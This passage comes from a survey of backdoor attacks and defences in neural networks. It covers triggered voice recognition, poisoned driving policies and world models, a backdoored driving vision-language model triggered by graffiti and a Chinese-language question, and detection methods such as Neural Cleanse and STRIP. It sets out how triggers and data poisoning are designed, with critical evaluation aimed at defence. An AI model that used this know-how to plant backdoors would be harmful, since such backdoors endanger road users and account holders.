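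The attack also worked when the recordings were played aloud. For each network, the researchers played 200 recordings containing the trigger through a smartphone and recorded them with a computer one metre away in an ordinary room. The attack succeeded in 96.5% of cases for ECAPA-TDNN, 99.0% for x-vector and 78.0% for RawNet3. With the same kind of speech in files, the rates were 100%, 98.5% and 96.0%. The researchers report no comparable test with untriggered recordings, so some of the successes may be ordinary recognition errors in the target's favour.

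Tests with simulated echoes show why such a control matters. In a room where sound takes half a second to die away, ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy on normal speech fell from 98.9% to 55.3%, while the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time. Loud background music had a similar effect. A system this inaccurate would turn away many legitimate customers, which would be a problem even without a backdoor attack.

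No test involved a real telephone call. The closest was a filter that removed frequencies above 3,400 Hz, which the researchers tried as a defence. The attack success rate stayed above 96% on all three networks, but on two of them accuracy on normal speech fell below 14%, which makes their results hard to interpret. The third, RawNet3, still identified the speaker in 94.1% of normal recordings and gave the attacker's answer for 98.2% of triggered ones. This is better evidence that the trigger could survive a telephone's narrow frequency band, but a real call would also compress the audio and lose some data. All the tests were of identification, so it remains unknown whether the trigger would make a caller's voice match a newly enrolled customer's closely enough to pass verification.

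### Screening recordings for raised pitch

Mohammadi and colleagues developed a defence against the trigger that raises the pitch and adds a masked tone. It examines users' recordings before they enter the training data. For each recording, it computes

score = w₁P + w₂H + w₃ Var(P)/P + w₄ Var(H)/H.

P is the average pitch, H is the energy above 4,000 Hz, Var measures how much each varies, and the w's are weights that the defender chooses. A high score marks the recording as suspicious. The system combines the scores of a user's ten recordings, and a small neural network then provides a second check. The researchers tested the method on 2,218 users from LibriSpeech, 988 from VoxCeleb and both groups together, with the trigger in 5% of the accounts.

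The defence reportedly cut the attack success rate from 95–100% to 4.2% on LibriSpeech, 11.1% on VoxCeleb and 15.2% on the combined data. The starting figure comes from an earlier paper on one-second commands and was not measured again. The later figures appear to be the share of triggered accounts that the second check missed, not the share of triggered recordings that fool a speaker recognition network. The defence finds many triggered accounts, but the comparison does not show how far it reduces successful attacks.

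On VoxCeleb, the first stage also wrongly flagged 28 legitimate accounts and set aside another 59, mostly legitimate, for manual review, together nearly 9% of all accounts. The screening took four to six seconds per user, which is fast enough for enrolment. The printed decision rule labels an account legitimate when a large share of its recordings look suspicious, but the results show that the researchers meant the opposite, so the rule needs checking before anyone implements the method.

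All these tests used sound files. The defence relies partly on energy above 4,000 Hz, which a traditional telephone call hardly carries, so it may miss more triggers in call-centre recordings. It would probably also miss the group-delay trigger, because that filter barely changes the pitch or the energy at each frequency.

### Cloning the voice instead

Cloning a voice is usually an easier way to get past a voice check than planting a backdoor. According to TVN24's *Przekonująco klonują głosy. Takie przestępstwa bankowe coraz trudniej wykryć*, a program can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, which criminals take from social media or record during an earlier call. Some tools also change the caller's voice during a live conversation. Kamel and colleagues report that security testers have broken into working bank systems with speech from easily available cloning tools.

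The best-known voice frauds are weaker evidence about speaker verification, because the voices deceived people and the accounts mention no speaker recognition network that checked them. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* describes an entrepreneur who sent several million francs to an account in Asia after two weeks of calls in what sounded like a business partner's voice. Kamel's survey presents similar frauds, including the loss of $25 million at the engineering company Arup in 2024, as proof that voice authentication is vulnerable.

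An attacker can clone a voice without access to a bank's training data or suppliers. The attacker can use the same clone against the staff and software of several banks, whereas a backdoor works only where the tampered network is in use. Kamel and colleagues therefore rate the feasibility of poisoning as low and that of cloning as high.

A backdoor has one clear advantage over voice cloning in that the attacker can speak in his own voice. If the trigger is a click, the call contains no synthetic speech for a liveness check to detect, whereas cloning programs often leave traces in the sound. Several people could use the same backdoor, and a customer could not protect himself by keeping recordings of his voice off the internet. The advantage is still partly theoretical, because neither the click experiments nor the group-delay experiments put a liveness check in front of the network. In face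 recognition, such a check rejected most people who wore a patch.

In verification, the attacker also relies more on recordings. Fortier and colleagues had to compare recordings of customers and training speakers to find customers who sounded like training speakers. An attacker who already has recordings of the customer could use them to clone the voice without any poisoning.

A backdoor in the liveness check could be more useful to the attacker. He would clone the customer's voice and add a trigger that made the check accept it as live, much as a backdoored face system might accept a printed photograph. As with iris liveness checks, the open-set obstacle would not apply, so he would not need a training speaker who resembled the customer. The attack would work even if the recognition network were clean, so replacing that network would not stop it.

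## Unmanned vehicle control

An unmanned vehicle uses neural networks to detect what is around it and, in newer designs, to choose how to steer, accelerate and brake. A backdoor in such a network can make the vehicle move wrongly, and people may have less than a second to correct it. However, the attacker has to make the trigger work on a road in front of moving sensors, a difficulty that doesn't arise in attacks on face, iris or voice recognition.

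### Vehicles already in service

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It has 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. According to unnamed sources, the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. In California, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

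Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas and reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury. Like an acceptance test, this analysis cannot rule out a backdoor even if it is right, because the cars may never have encountered a trigger.

Russia's unmanned trucks still have a person in the cab. GLONASS, whose platform records their journeys, told the news agency ПРАЙМ that by 19 November 2026, 129 trucks run by Yandex, Navio and KAMAZ had covered more than 22.5 million km without an accident since 2023 (*Беспилотные грузовики проехали более 22,5 миллионов километров без аварий*, 2026). They use the M-11 between Moscow and St Petersburg, the M-4, the M-12 and the Central Ring Road around Moscow. In May, the head of GLONASS said the trucks were covering about 250,000 km a week (Aris, *Autonomous trucks clock 250,000 km a week on Russian highways*, 2026).

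The trucks drove themselves for only part of that distance. GLONASS and the transport ministry began measuring the automated share only in November. Nine trucks drove themselves for 66% of the distance on average and for up to 98% on some routes, according to the broadcaster Vesti (*Минтранс и "ГЛОНАСС" начали измерять долю автономного пробега робофур*). Part of the gap arises because test drivers in KAMAZ's 18 trucks do the manoeuvring at the start and end of each trip, though on the motorway they monitor the automated system (SeaNews, *6 млн километров*, 2026). A Yandex truck has since driven the roughly 700 km of the M-11 without intervention, with a test driver in the seat (Агентство «Москва», *Роботрак «Яндекса» впервые в РФ проехал трассу М11 «Нева» полностью автономно*).

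Transport Minister Andrei Nikitin plans to put trucks with nobody in the cab on public roads in 2028, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*Никитин: Беспилотные грузовики могут появиться на дорогах России к 2028 году*, 2026). A person in the cab could then no longer take the wheel when the neural network makes a mistake.

Driverless rail is at an earlier stage in Russia. In spring 2026, a deputy transport minister described driverless trams and commuter trains as experimental, according to Рамблер's *Пробег беспилотных грузовиков в России превысил 14,5 млн км*. A train cannot steer, so a backdoor could only change when it brakes or accelerates, or whether it detects an obstacle or signal.

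### From the sensors to the wheels

KAMAZ's trucks use cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture colours, signs and lane markings, but a single camera measures distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long each takes to return:

distance = (speed of light × travel time) / 2.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has reflected off something 30 metres away. Lidar gives the shape and position of objects, but normally not the text on a sign. Radar uses radio waves in the same way. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog.

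In a modular system, separate programs turn these measurements into movement. A detection network finds vehicles, people, signs and lane lines, and a tracker follows each object over time. A prediction network estimates where the objects will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses these estimates to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into commands for the steering, engine and brakes.

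| Step | Result | What a backdoor there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Objects, signs, lane lines | Omit a pedestrian, misread a sign or shift a lane line |
| Prediction | Future positions of other road users | Miss that a car is about to cut in |
| Planning | Path and speed | Choose a path out of the lane |
| Control | Steering, engine and brake commands | Normally nothing, because fixed formulas do this step |

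A small error early in the chain can be enough. Suppose that a backdoor makes the detected lane turn 2° away from the real one. KAMAZ limits its trucks to 89 km/h, or 24.7 metres per second, so a truck that followed the false lane would move sideways at

24.7 × sin 2° ≈ 0.86 metres per second.

A truck 2.55 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has 0.6 metres to spare on each side. It would reach the line after about 0.7 seconds, before most people could react. The planner and controller would both have worked correctly with the lane data they received.

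### One network for the whole task

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one network that maps sensor readings to steering and throttle, so a backdoor in that network can directly change how the vehicle moves. In 2018, Liu and colleagues tampered with a network of this kind that steered a car in a simulator.

In a modular system, an engineer who investigates a crash can see whether the detector missed a pedestrian, and another program can compare the detector's list of objects with the lidar readings. An end-to-end network may provide no such list, so a safeguard has to check the steering command directly. Some newer, intermediate designs use a video network to predict the next few seconds, or a language model to describe the scene, and pass the result to a separate planner.

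Tests of driving networks can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test feeds the network recorded data, which its outputs cannot change, and compares those outputs with the correct ones. In a closed-loop test, the network's steering moves the vehicle, which changes what the sensors record next. The vehicle may recover from one wrong output, or a series of small errors may take it off the road. An open-loop test cannot show which will happen, so its attack success rate does not measure how often an attack would cause a crash.

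### The stop sign of 2017

The best-known driving example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues backdoored a network that detected American traffic signs and classified them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a sticky note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs hardly changed. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow sticky note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

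The backdoor partly survived retraining for Swedish signs. The trigger still lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average, but it no longer made the network give a single answer chosen by the attacker. Yao and colleagues later developed latent backdoors that still produce the attacker's chosen answer after retraining, including on traffic signs.

These experiments involved no driving, and a moving car's camera would capture the sticker differently. With a camera that spreads a 60° view over 1,920 pixels, a sticker 7.6 cm wide covers about two pixels at 60 metres and nine at 15 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once. By the time the sticker was clear, the camera would have photographed the sign dozens of times and the car should already be braking. The attack would need a larger trigger or a camera with a narrower view, and the network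 would have to override its earlier readings.

Researchers have since moved to triggers that are easier to see from a car, such as the umbrella in *CIS-BA*, which is much larger than a sticky note. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. They describe two physical attacks on lane detection that use fixed patterns in the camera's view, and language-model drivers that give a dangerous instruction when an object such as a balloon appears. They consider all such visual triggers too sensitive to viewing conditions.

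The evidence for drones is more indirect. Menisov and colleagues backdoored a classifier of aerial photographs, which shows that a network that interprets a drone's view of the ground can contain a backdoor. But the classifier only labelled still pictures and did not steer a drone, so the experiment does not show that the trigger would work as the drone's height and angle changed, or that a wrong label would alter its course. A small drone can also carry fewer spare sensors than a truck, because each one adds weight.

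### Other cars as the trigger

Chen and colleagues used the movement of other cars as the trigger instead of a visual pattern. In their simplest trigger, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. In another, one car passes while a second overtakes. In the third, one car overtakes and another brakes suddenly ahead on the left. The tampered network responds by turning sharply left or braking hard. The attackers do not have to touch the victim's car or drive in an obviously aggressive way.

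The driving networks learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of recorded drives with a reward for every step. Training looks for the driving policy that gives the largest expected value of

Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ the steering and throttle, r the reward, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The attacker changes the recorded action after the trigger to the dangerous one and gives it a high reward. A company that labels driving data could do this without knowing how the developer trains the network. Chen and colleagues note that the public driving collections nuScenes and PandaSet credit an outside firm, Scale AI, for their labels.

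At first the tampered networks also reacted to similar manoeuvres, such as a single car passing. These false alarms made 78 to 100% of the drives fail. The researchers therefore added recordings of near misses in which the car continued to drive correctly. They used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when events happen, to separate the two cases. For two cars the condition has the form

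Φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂,

where φ₁ says that the first car reaches a certain area within a certain time, φ₂ says the same of the second car, and ∧ means "and". With the near misses in the training data, false alarms made at most 13% of the drives fail.

The researchers tested five learning methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table shows the share of 100 drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely. The hard map includes crossroads and roundabouts.

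| Learning method | Map | Clean network | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| COptiDICE | Hard | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| BCQ | Easy | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| BCQ | Hard | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| BC | Easy | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| BC | Hard | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| BC-safe | Easy | 23% | 35% | 92% |
| BC-safe | Hard | 27% | 36% | 71% |
| CDT | Easy | 10% | 15% | 73% |
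| CDT | Hard | 22% | 34% | 65% |

The test was closed-loop, so the networks were judged on complete simulated drives. The trigger greatly increased the number of failures for most of them, but on the hard map it made no difference to BC, which imitates the recorded driving. The backdoors were also less well hidden on the hard map. BCQ had no failures there when clean but failed in 37% of drives with an inactive backdoor, which any comparison with a clean network would reveal. BCQ showed no such damage on the easy map, so a developer who tested only simple roads might miss the backdoor.

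The simulated car received 259 numbers describing its own motion, its route and the distances to its surroundings, so it did not have to recognise vehicles in camera images or lidar point clouds. The results show that a driving policy can learn this kind of trigger, but the study included no driving on real roads, where a system would first have to measure the other cars' movements accurately enough.

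The triggers may also be too common for a hidden attack. Chen and colleagues searched American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006 and found that 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770, were of the two-sided kind. They consider this rare, but if other cars passed each vehicle in a fleet of 100 ten times a day, the fleet would meet the trigger more than once a day, and the developer would soon have reason to investigate the unexplained left turns. The other two triggers were somewhat rarer, at 0.10% and 0.065%, figures the researchers call approximate. An attacker could choose a more complicated manoeuvre, but the success rate fell as the number of cars in the trigger increased.

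Of two defences applied during training, smoothing the recorded actions reduced failures caused by sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but prevented none of the failures caused by left turns. The other defence, which limited each example's influence on the weights and added random noise, prevented neither kind of failure.

### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures. In a vehicle, it might assess whether a collision is likely or recommend what the car should do next. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor in two sizes of such a model. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall in the camera's view with a question in Chinese instead of the usual English. When both were present, the model included the attacker's text in its answer.

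The researchers took recorded street scenes from nuScenes, each photographed by six cameras, and used an image generator to add the graffiti to the pictures. The test was open-loop, so the model only wrote text and did not control a real or simulated vehicle.

| Trigger | Smaller model, 2.5% / 5% / 10% poisoned | Larger model, 2.5% / 5% / 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese | 75% / 85% / 100% | 75% / 95% / 100% |
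| Chinese only | 60% / 95% / 100% | 95% / 90% / 100% |
| Graffiti only | 10% / 15% / 65% | 5% / 10% / 20% |
| Fixed patch, as in *BadNets* | 20% / 25% / 40% | 30% / 35% / 45% |

According to the abstract, 10% poisoning gives a 90% success rate, but the tables show 100% at that level. The 90% figure is the larger model's average over the three poisoning rates. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers used only about 20 triggered examples. Even if all 20 succeeded, the true rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

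Nearly all of the effect comes from the language. In the larger model, Chinese alone was slightly more effective on average than the combination, and graffiti alone was less effective than the old fixed patch. Somebody on the street can paint a wall but normally cannot choose the language of the vehicle's internal questions. If those questions are always in English, the attacker has only the graffiti, and the larger model responds to it at most 20% of the time. A passenger who can talk to the model, or a supplier who can change the questions, would have a better chance because they could choose the language.

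Wang and colleagues also claim that the backdoor improves ordinary answers. With 10% poisoning, the larger model's score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 57.07 to 64.73, but two other measures of answer quality fell slightly, from 70.72 to 69.80 and from 3.10 to 3.05. The claim of a general improvement is therefore too strong, although a buyer who compared these scores would have little reason to reject the tampered model.

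### A rider missing from the forecast

A video world model receives the last few camera pictures and predicts the next ones. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, tampered with such a model so that it predicted a clear road when a delivery rider in yellow was coming towards the car. The system they attacked works in two stages:

H = F(recent pictures),

path = G(H, route).

F is the world model, H is its internal description of the next few seconds, and G is a separate network that plans the car's path. The researchers tampered only with F and trained G on clean data.

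Each training clip had four past pictures and four future pictures, which the model had to predict. In the poisoned clips, the researchers inserted the rider into the past pictures but not the future ones, so the model learned that this rider disappears. Someone who inspected only the future pictures would find nothing wrong, because they were all genuine recordings. Editing 1,500 pictures was enough to poison 5% of the clips.

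| Outcome when the rider appears in all four past pictures | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the prediction | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planner continues when it should yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

When the rider was visible in only some of the earlier images, both failures occurred together in 64.8% of cases at the higher poisoning rate. The tampered models scored slightly better than the clean one on ordinary prediction and planning, so the usual metrics would not have revealed the backdoor.

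The clean model lost the rider in nearly one case in five, which is already a serious failure. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/80, which suggests a test set of about 80 clips. That is enough to show a difference as large as the one between 12.5% and 86.2%, but not to measure either figure precisely.

The test was again open-loop. Shuai and colleagues digitally inserted the rider into recorded clips from one front camera and counted a planned path as dangerous if it continued towards the rider. No car followed the path, and they did not measure collisions. A real system would receive new images as it approached and might correct itself, unless the trigger also kept the rider out of every new prediction. The researchers say they cannot generalise their results to other models, systems with several sensors or closed-loop driving.

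The backdoor was also less specific than its purpose required. A rider in blue triggered both failures in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Yellow delivery clothing is common in some cities, so the backdoor could cause a collision with no attacker nearby. A test with many cyclists in different clothes might well expose the backdoor, but a test that reported only average picture quality would not.

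### What the rest of the vehicle can stop

The studies of passing cars, graffiti and the missing rider did not test the attacks against a complete vehicle with safeguards such as several sensor types, maps and independent braking. The following table is therefore a judgement based on how each attack works.

| Attack | What would probably help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker turns a stop sign into a speed limit | A map that contains the sign, and earlier readings from farther away | Lidar and radar, which do not read the sign |
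| Passing cars cause a sharp left turn | A separate check that the path stays in the lane and clear of other cars | More sensors, because they all detect the same real cars |
| Passing cars cause hard braking | A separate check for something to brake for | Emergency braking, which can only brake more |
| Graffiti and a Chinese question change an answer | Fixed questions in one language, and no direct control by the model's text | Lidar, radar and maps |
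| A yellow rider disappears from the forecast | A separate detector and tracker, or braking based on lidar or radar | Maps, which do not contain moving people |

Maps are most useful against false signs and lane lines. Navio (2024) says its high-definition maps help its trucks navigate and obey traffic rules even in bad weather or where markings are missing. A truck that knows its position accurately could use such a map to reject a lane that suddenly turns 2° to the left. But the map may be wrong at roadworks, where the vehicle has to rely more on its sensors. Some of the guidance comes from outside the vehicle. Russian Highways' *Unmanned truck traffic launched down the Central Ring Road* (2025) credits the road's automated traffic management system with keeping the trucks safe, so that system needs protection too.

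Using several sensor types protects against a backdoor only if the vehicle compares their results. A rider missing from the world model's prediction would still reflect laser pulses and radio waves, so a separate program could detect him and brake. But if one network combines all the sensor data first, a backdoor in that network can make it ignore the lidar and radar too. A second detection network from the same supplier may have learned the same backdoor from the same training data.

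Tracking objects over time works well against a trigger that appears briefly or becomes legible late, like the sticky note, but less well against one that the attacker can keep in view. The missing-rider attack was most successful when the rider stayed visible in every past picture. A tracker outside the world model could still stop this attack by keeping the rider on its list until the sensors showed that he had gone. The passing-car triggers unfold over several seconds, so tracking objects for longer gives the backdoor more of the information it needs.

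Rule-based emergency braking commonly uses the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Consider a truck at 89 km/h with a stationary obstacle ahead. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the truck by 5 metres per second every second, it needs

24.7 × 0.5 + 24.7² / (2 × 5) ≈ 73 metres

to stop, which corresponds to a time to collision of about three seconds. If the rule waits until 1.5 seconds remain, to avoid braking for harmless objects, the truck hits the obstacle at about 69 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same late rule would stop it just in time, with 12.5 metres available and about 11 needed. Emergency braking could therefore defeat the missing-rider attack in slow city traffic but might only soften the collision on a motorway.

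Automatic braking would do less against the sharp left turn, because braking does not cancel the steering command and the sensors may find nothing directly ahead until the car has begun to leave its lane. Defending against that attack requires a check between the driving network and the steering to reject any path that crosses a lane line or comes too close to another vehicle. Such a rule is hard to write because a car sometimes has to leave its lane to avoid a crash.

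A safeguard against unexplained braking might cancel braking when lidar and radar detect nothing, but it could then also cancel braking for a pedestrian detected only by the camera. Designers would normally prefer unnecessary braking to a missed obstacle, and an attacker could exploit that preference to cause a rear-end collision.

Remote operators are too slow to prevent most of these failures, because a car at motorway speed travels another 25 metres for each second they take to respond. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that Waymo's expansion also requires teleoperators. They can help a car that has stopped or reported a problem, but a backdoored network gives a wrong answer without reporting a problem.

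Remote control is more useful after the first incident. ПРАЙМ reports that GLONASS and the Russian truck developers are testing a way to stop the trucks centrally in an emergency, along with protection against cyberattacks. If one truck swerved for no visible reason, operators could halt the others running the same software while they investigated. The stop command would have to work without the driving network. It would also need strong protection, because anyone who took control of it could halt trucks on all four motorways without a backdoor.

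## Finding and removing a backdoor

An inspector can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained network, or in the inputs the system receives in use. A developer usually has access to all three. The operator of a border gate may have only the network and the camera pictures, and a company that sends recordings to a supplier's server does not have the network. Many methods with good published results need something the operator lacks.

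### Checking the training data

If an attacker puts an employee's name on pictures of strangers that contain the trigger, that name will cover two groups of pictures, the employee's own and the strangers'. To find them, an inspector records the output of the network's last hidden layer for every picture with that name. The inspector can then use activation clustering, which sorts these outputs into groups and identifies any abnormal group, or spectral signatures, which finds the direction in which the outputs vary most and discards the pictures whose outputs lie farthest along it.

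*From Detection to Correction* describes activation clustering as too complex for most deployments and reports that spectral signatures perform poorly against subtle backdoors. Checks at this stage, including early identity pruning for faces and screening voice recordings for raised pitch, also miss any backdoor that someone writes into the weights later.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who has the finished network and some clean, correctly labelled pictures can try to work out the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 method of Wang and colleagues, uses the fact that a small change to the pictures is enough to make a backdoored network recognise everybody as the person the attacker chose, whereas it takes a large change to make a clean network recognise everybody as one particular person.

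The inspector picks a class t and looks for a pattern v and a mask m that send every picture to it. To get the changed picture x̃, the inspector adds v to a clean picture as an attacker adds a trigger, except that each mask value mᵢⱼ can lie anywhere between 0 (the pixel stays as it was) and 1 (the pattern replaces it). The search minimises

Σ L(f(x̃), t) + β Σ mᵢⱼ.

The first sum runs over the clean pictures and is small when the network answers t for all of them. The second is the size of the mask, and β sets how much size counts. The search works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and only m and v change. A larger β gives a smaller pattern, but if β is too large the pattern no longer changes the network's answers. (Menisov and colleagues state the effect of β on size the wrong way round.)

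The inspector repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes. *Neural Cleanse* does this with the median, because one extreme value hardly affects it. Here are five invented sizes, in pixels:

| Class | Pattern size | Distance from the median (96) | Distance divided by 11.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 104 | 8 | 0.7 |
| C | 21 | 75 | 6.3 |
| D | 88 | 8 | 0.7 |
| E | 110 | 14 | 1.2 |

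The median of the distances is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 11.9. A class is suspect if its pattern is smaller than the median pattern and its value in the last column exceeds 2, so the inspector would suspect class C.

The test can miss backdoors. In the same example, if the attacker had used a larger trigger and class C needed 75 pixels, its value would be 1.8 and it would pass. If three of the five classes had backdoors with patterns of about 20 pixels, the median would also be about 20 and none of the three would stand out.

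### Aerial photographs, digits and faces

Menisov and colleagues applied this search to their three backdoored classifiers. In each, the pattern for the attacker's class was much smaller than the patterns for the other classes. They then tried two ways of removing the backdoor, both using the reconstructed trigger.

For pruning, they compared how strongly each unit in a late layer responded to pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger, and switched off the quarter of the units with the largest differences. For what they call unlearning, they trained the network for one more pass on a fifth of the original training data and an equal amount of data that carried the reconstructed trigger but kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn to ignore the trigger. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures first and the attack success rate second.

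| Images | With the backdoor | After pruning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs | 87.19% / 97.41% | 79.95% / 3.17% | 85.77% / 3.93% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.99% / 99.88% | 78.41% / 2.95% | 85.56% / 3.59% |
| Faces | 44.65% / 99.96% | 3.99% / 3.38% | 41.95% / 4.30% |

The abstract gives better figures than the table. It puts the attack success rate at no more than 3%, but the table shows rates of up to 4.3%. It also puts the loss of quality at 8–10% compared with a network without a backdoor. That figure matches only the pruned aerial and digit networks, and only when they are compared with their accuracy while they still had the backdoor. Compared with clean networks, they lost about 14% and 20%.

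After pruning, the face network recognised only one face in 25, so its low attack success rate means little. Menisov and colleagues explain that the pruned units also helped to recognise other classes. Unlearning worked much better and reduced accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, but it requires part of the training data, which a buyer may not have.

The tests suited the method because every trigger was a small patch in the same corner. The paper reports no trials on clean networks, so the false alarm rate is unknown. If several triggers lead to the same class, the search finds only one of them, so the paper suggests repeating the procedure until it finds no more triggers.

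### Where the search breaks down

The recognition network at a border gate produces only embeddings, so it has no list of classes to search. A developer who kept the final layer used in training could search through the people in the training data, but Le Roux and colleagues trained on 85,742 people. At an assumed one minute per person, the search would take about 60 days.

Without the list, an inspector could look for a small pattern that makes the faces of different people match each other, which is what the insider's attack needs. But this search gives only one pattern size, with no sizes from other classes to compare it with. A pattern that covers enough of the face makes strangers match in a clean network too, as the glasses did in the experiments of Le Roux and colleagues. The inspector would need clean networks of the same design to know what size is normal.

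Large, faint triggers are hard to find even with a list of classes. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, note that *Neural Cleanse* can miss a trigger spread over the whole picture, such as a faint overlay or a slight warping. Such a trigger needs a large mask, even if nobody would notice the change. Newer methods try to avoid this problem. FeatureRE searches the values in the network's inner layers instead of the pixels, and UNICORN searches both.

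The search also misses a latent backdoor, because the target is not among the pre-trained network's classes. In the face recognition experiments of Yao and colleagues, the search failed even after the customer had added the target class during training.

### Naming the object an attacker would wear

The reconstructed pattern is usually a blotch of pixels, which does not tell a guard what to look for. Raj and colleagues therefore use it as a clue to a real object. They first compute a pattern v that minimises the average of

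L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ TV(v) + λ₂ Σ |vᵢⱼ|

over clean faces x. TV(v) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search prefers patterns with few edges, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The program then goes through a catalogue of accessories and finds the position and size at which each one most resembles the pattern. Finally, it pastes each accessory onto test faces and ranks them by how often the network gives the attacker's answer.

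The researchers tested this on 50 tampered networks, each with its own trigger from a set of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, false moustaches and masks. The catalogue held similar objects but not the same ones. In 74% of the networks, the method's first five candidates included an object of the right kind and colour. Brute force, which pastes every object at many positions and sizes, succeeded in 56%. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the rates fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the method identified it in 20% of cases and brute force in none.

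These figures assume that the inspector already knows that the network has a backdoor and whom it lets the attacker impersonate. In a separate test with ten clean and ten tampered networks, the method flagged 94% of the tampered ones but also half of the clean ones. If one network in 100 on the market had a backdoor, the share of flagged networks that really had one would be

(0.94 × 0.01) / (0.94 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 2%.

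Raj and colleagues think that the false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses, accessories that a clean network associates with one person. An operator would want to know about those too, but they aren't evidence against the supplier. The networks identified people from a fixed list, so the method would need a different search to work on a gate's embeddings.

### Comparing the weights with those of clean networks

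Unnervik (2024) points out in the Lausanne doctoral thesis *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* that detection research has paid little or no attention to open-set networks. One method in the thesis needs neither a trigger nor a list of classes. The inspector collects clean networks of one design and condenses the weights of a layer into a smaller set of numbers that keeps most of the differences between networks. A statistical model then describes where clean networks usually lie. An unknown network that lies far from them has unusual weights, which gives the inspector a reason to look more closely.

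This requires clean networks of the same design, which a vendor could train but a customer who buys a proprietary network could not. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, organised such comparisons on a larger scale. Research teams received collections of clean and tampered networks, developed detectors on them and submitted the detectors to NIST, which ran them on networks the teams had not seen. A contest like this gives reliable error rates for the kinds of backdoor that the organisers planted. The detectors may do worse if an attacker chooses a different trigger or network design.

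### Screening live inputs

An operator who cannot examine the network can still examine what goes into it. The filter STRIP lays other pictures over the input, one after another, and watches the network's answers. An ordinary face becomes harder to recognise and the answers vary, but a strong trigger still shows through and the answer stays the same. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

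where pₖ is the probability of answer k. Four equally likely answers give H = 2, while a single certain answer gives H = 0, which would raise the alarm. According to *From Detection to Correction*, STRIP costs about 2% of accuracy on clean pictures and has difficulty with natural-looking triggers. It also needs a list of possible answers.

*From Detection to Correction* proposes a filter made of five commercial vision-language models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter asks each model to describe any suspicious sticker, makeup, accessory or noise in a picture. If at least three models report something, the filter treats the picture as poisoned. The researchers tested it on 100 pictures from each of three collections, two of faces and one of general objects. Each set of 100 included 10 to 17 pictures with a trigger.

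The vote caught all 37 tampered pictures and wrongly flagged 8 of the 263 clean ones. With so few tampered pictures, its true miss rate could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. The individual models were less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged nearly half of the clean pictures in one face collection and missed every tampered picture in the object collection. The researchers also asked the models about accessories that look digitally inserted, and had added the triggers to existing pictures, so a real hat worn in front of a camera might not look suspicious.

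After the vote, a second step changes the flagged picture until a classifier gives the right name. The abstract reports success in 100% of cases, but this is little evidence of how the step would perform at a working gate. The step requires the person's true name, which is what the gate is meant to establish, and it uses a classifier trained only on clean data. An operator who had such a classifier could use it instead of the suspect one. For one face collection, the correction could change each pixel by up to 66% of its full range. Far smaller changes can make a network identify a face as almost anyone, so the corrected answer does not prove that the trigger is gone.

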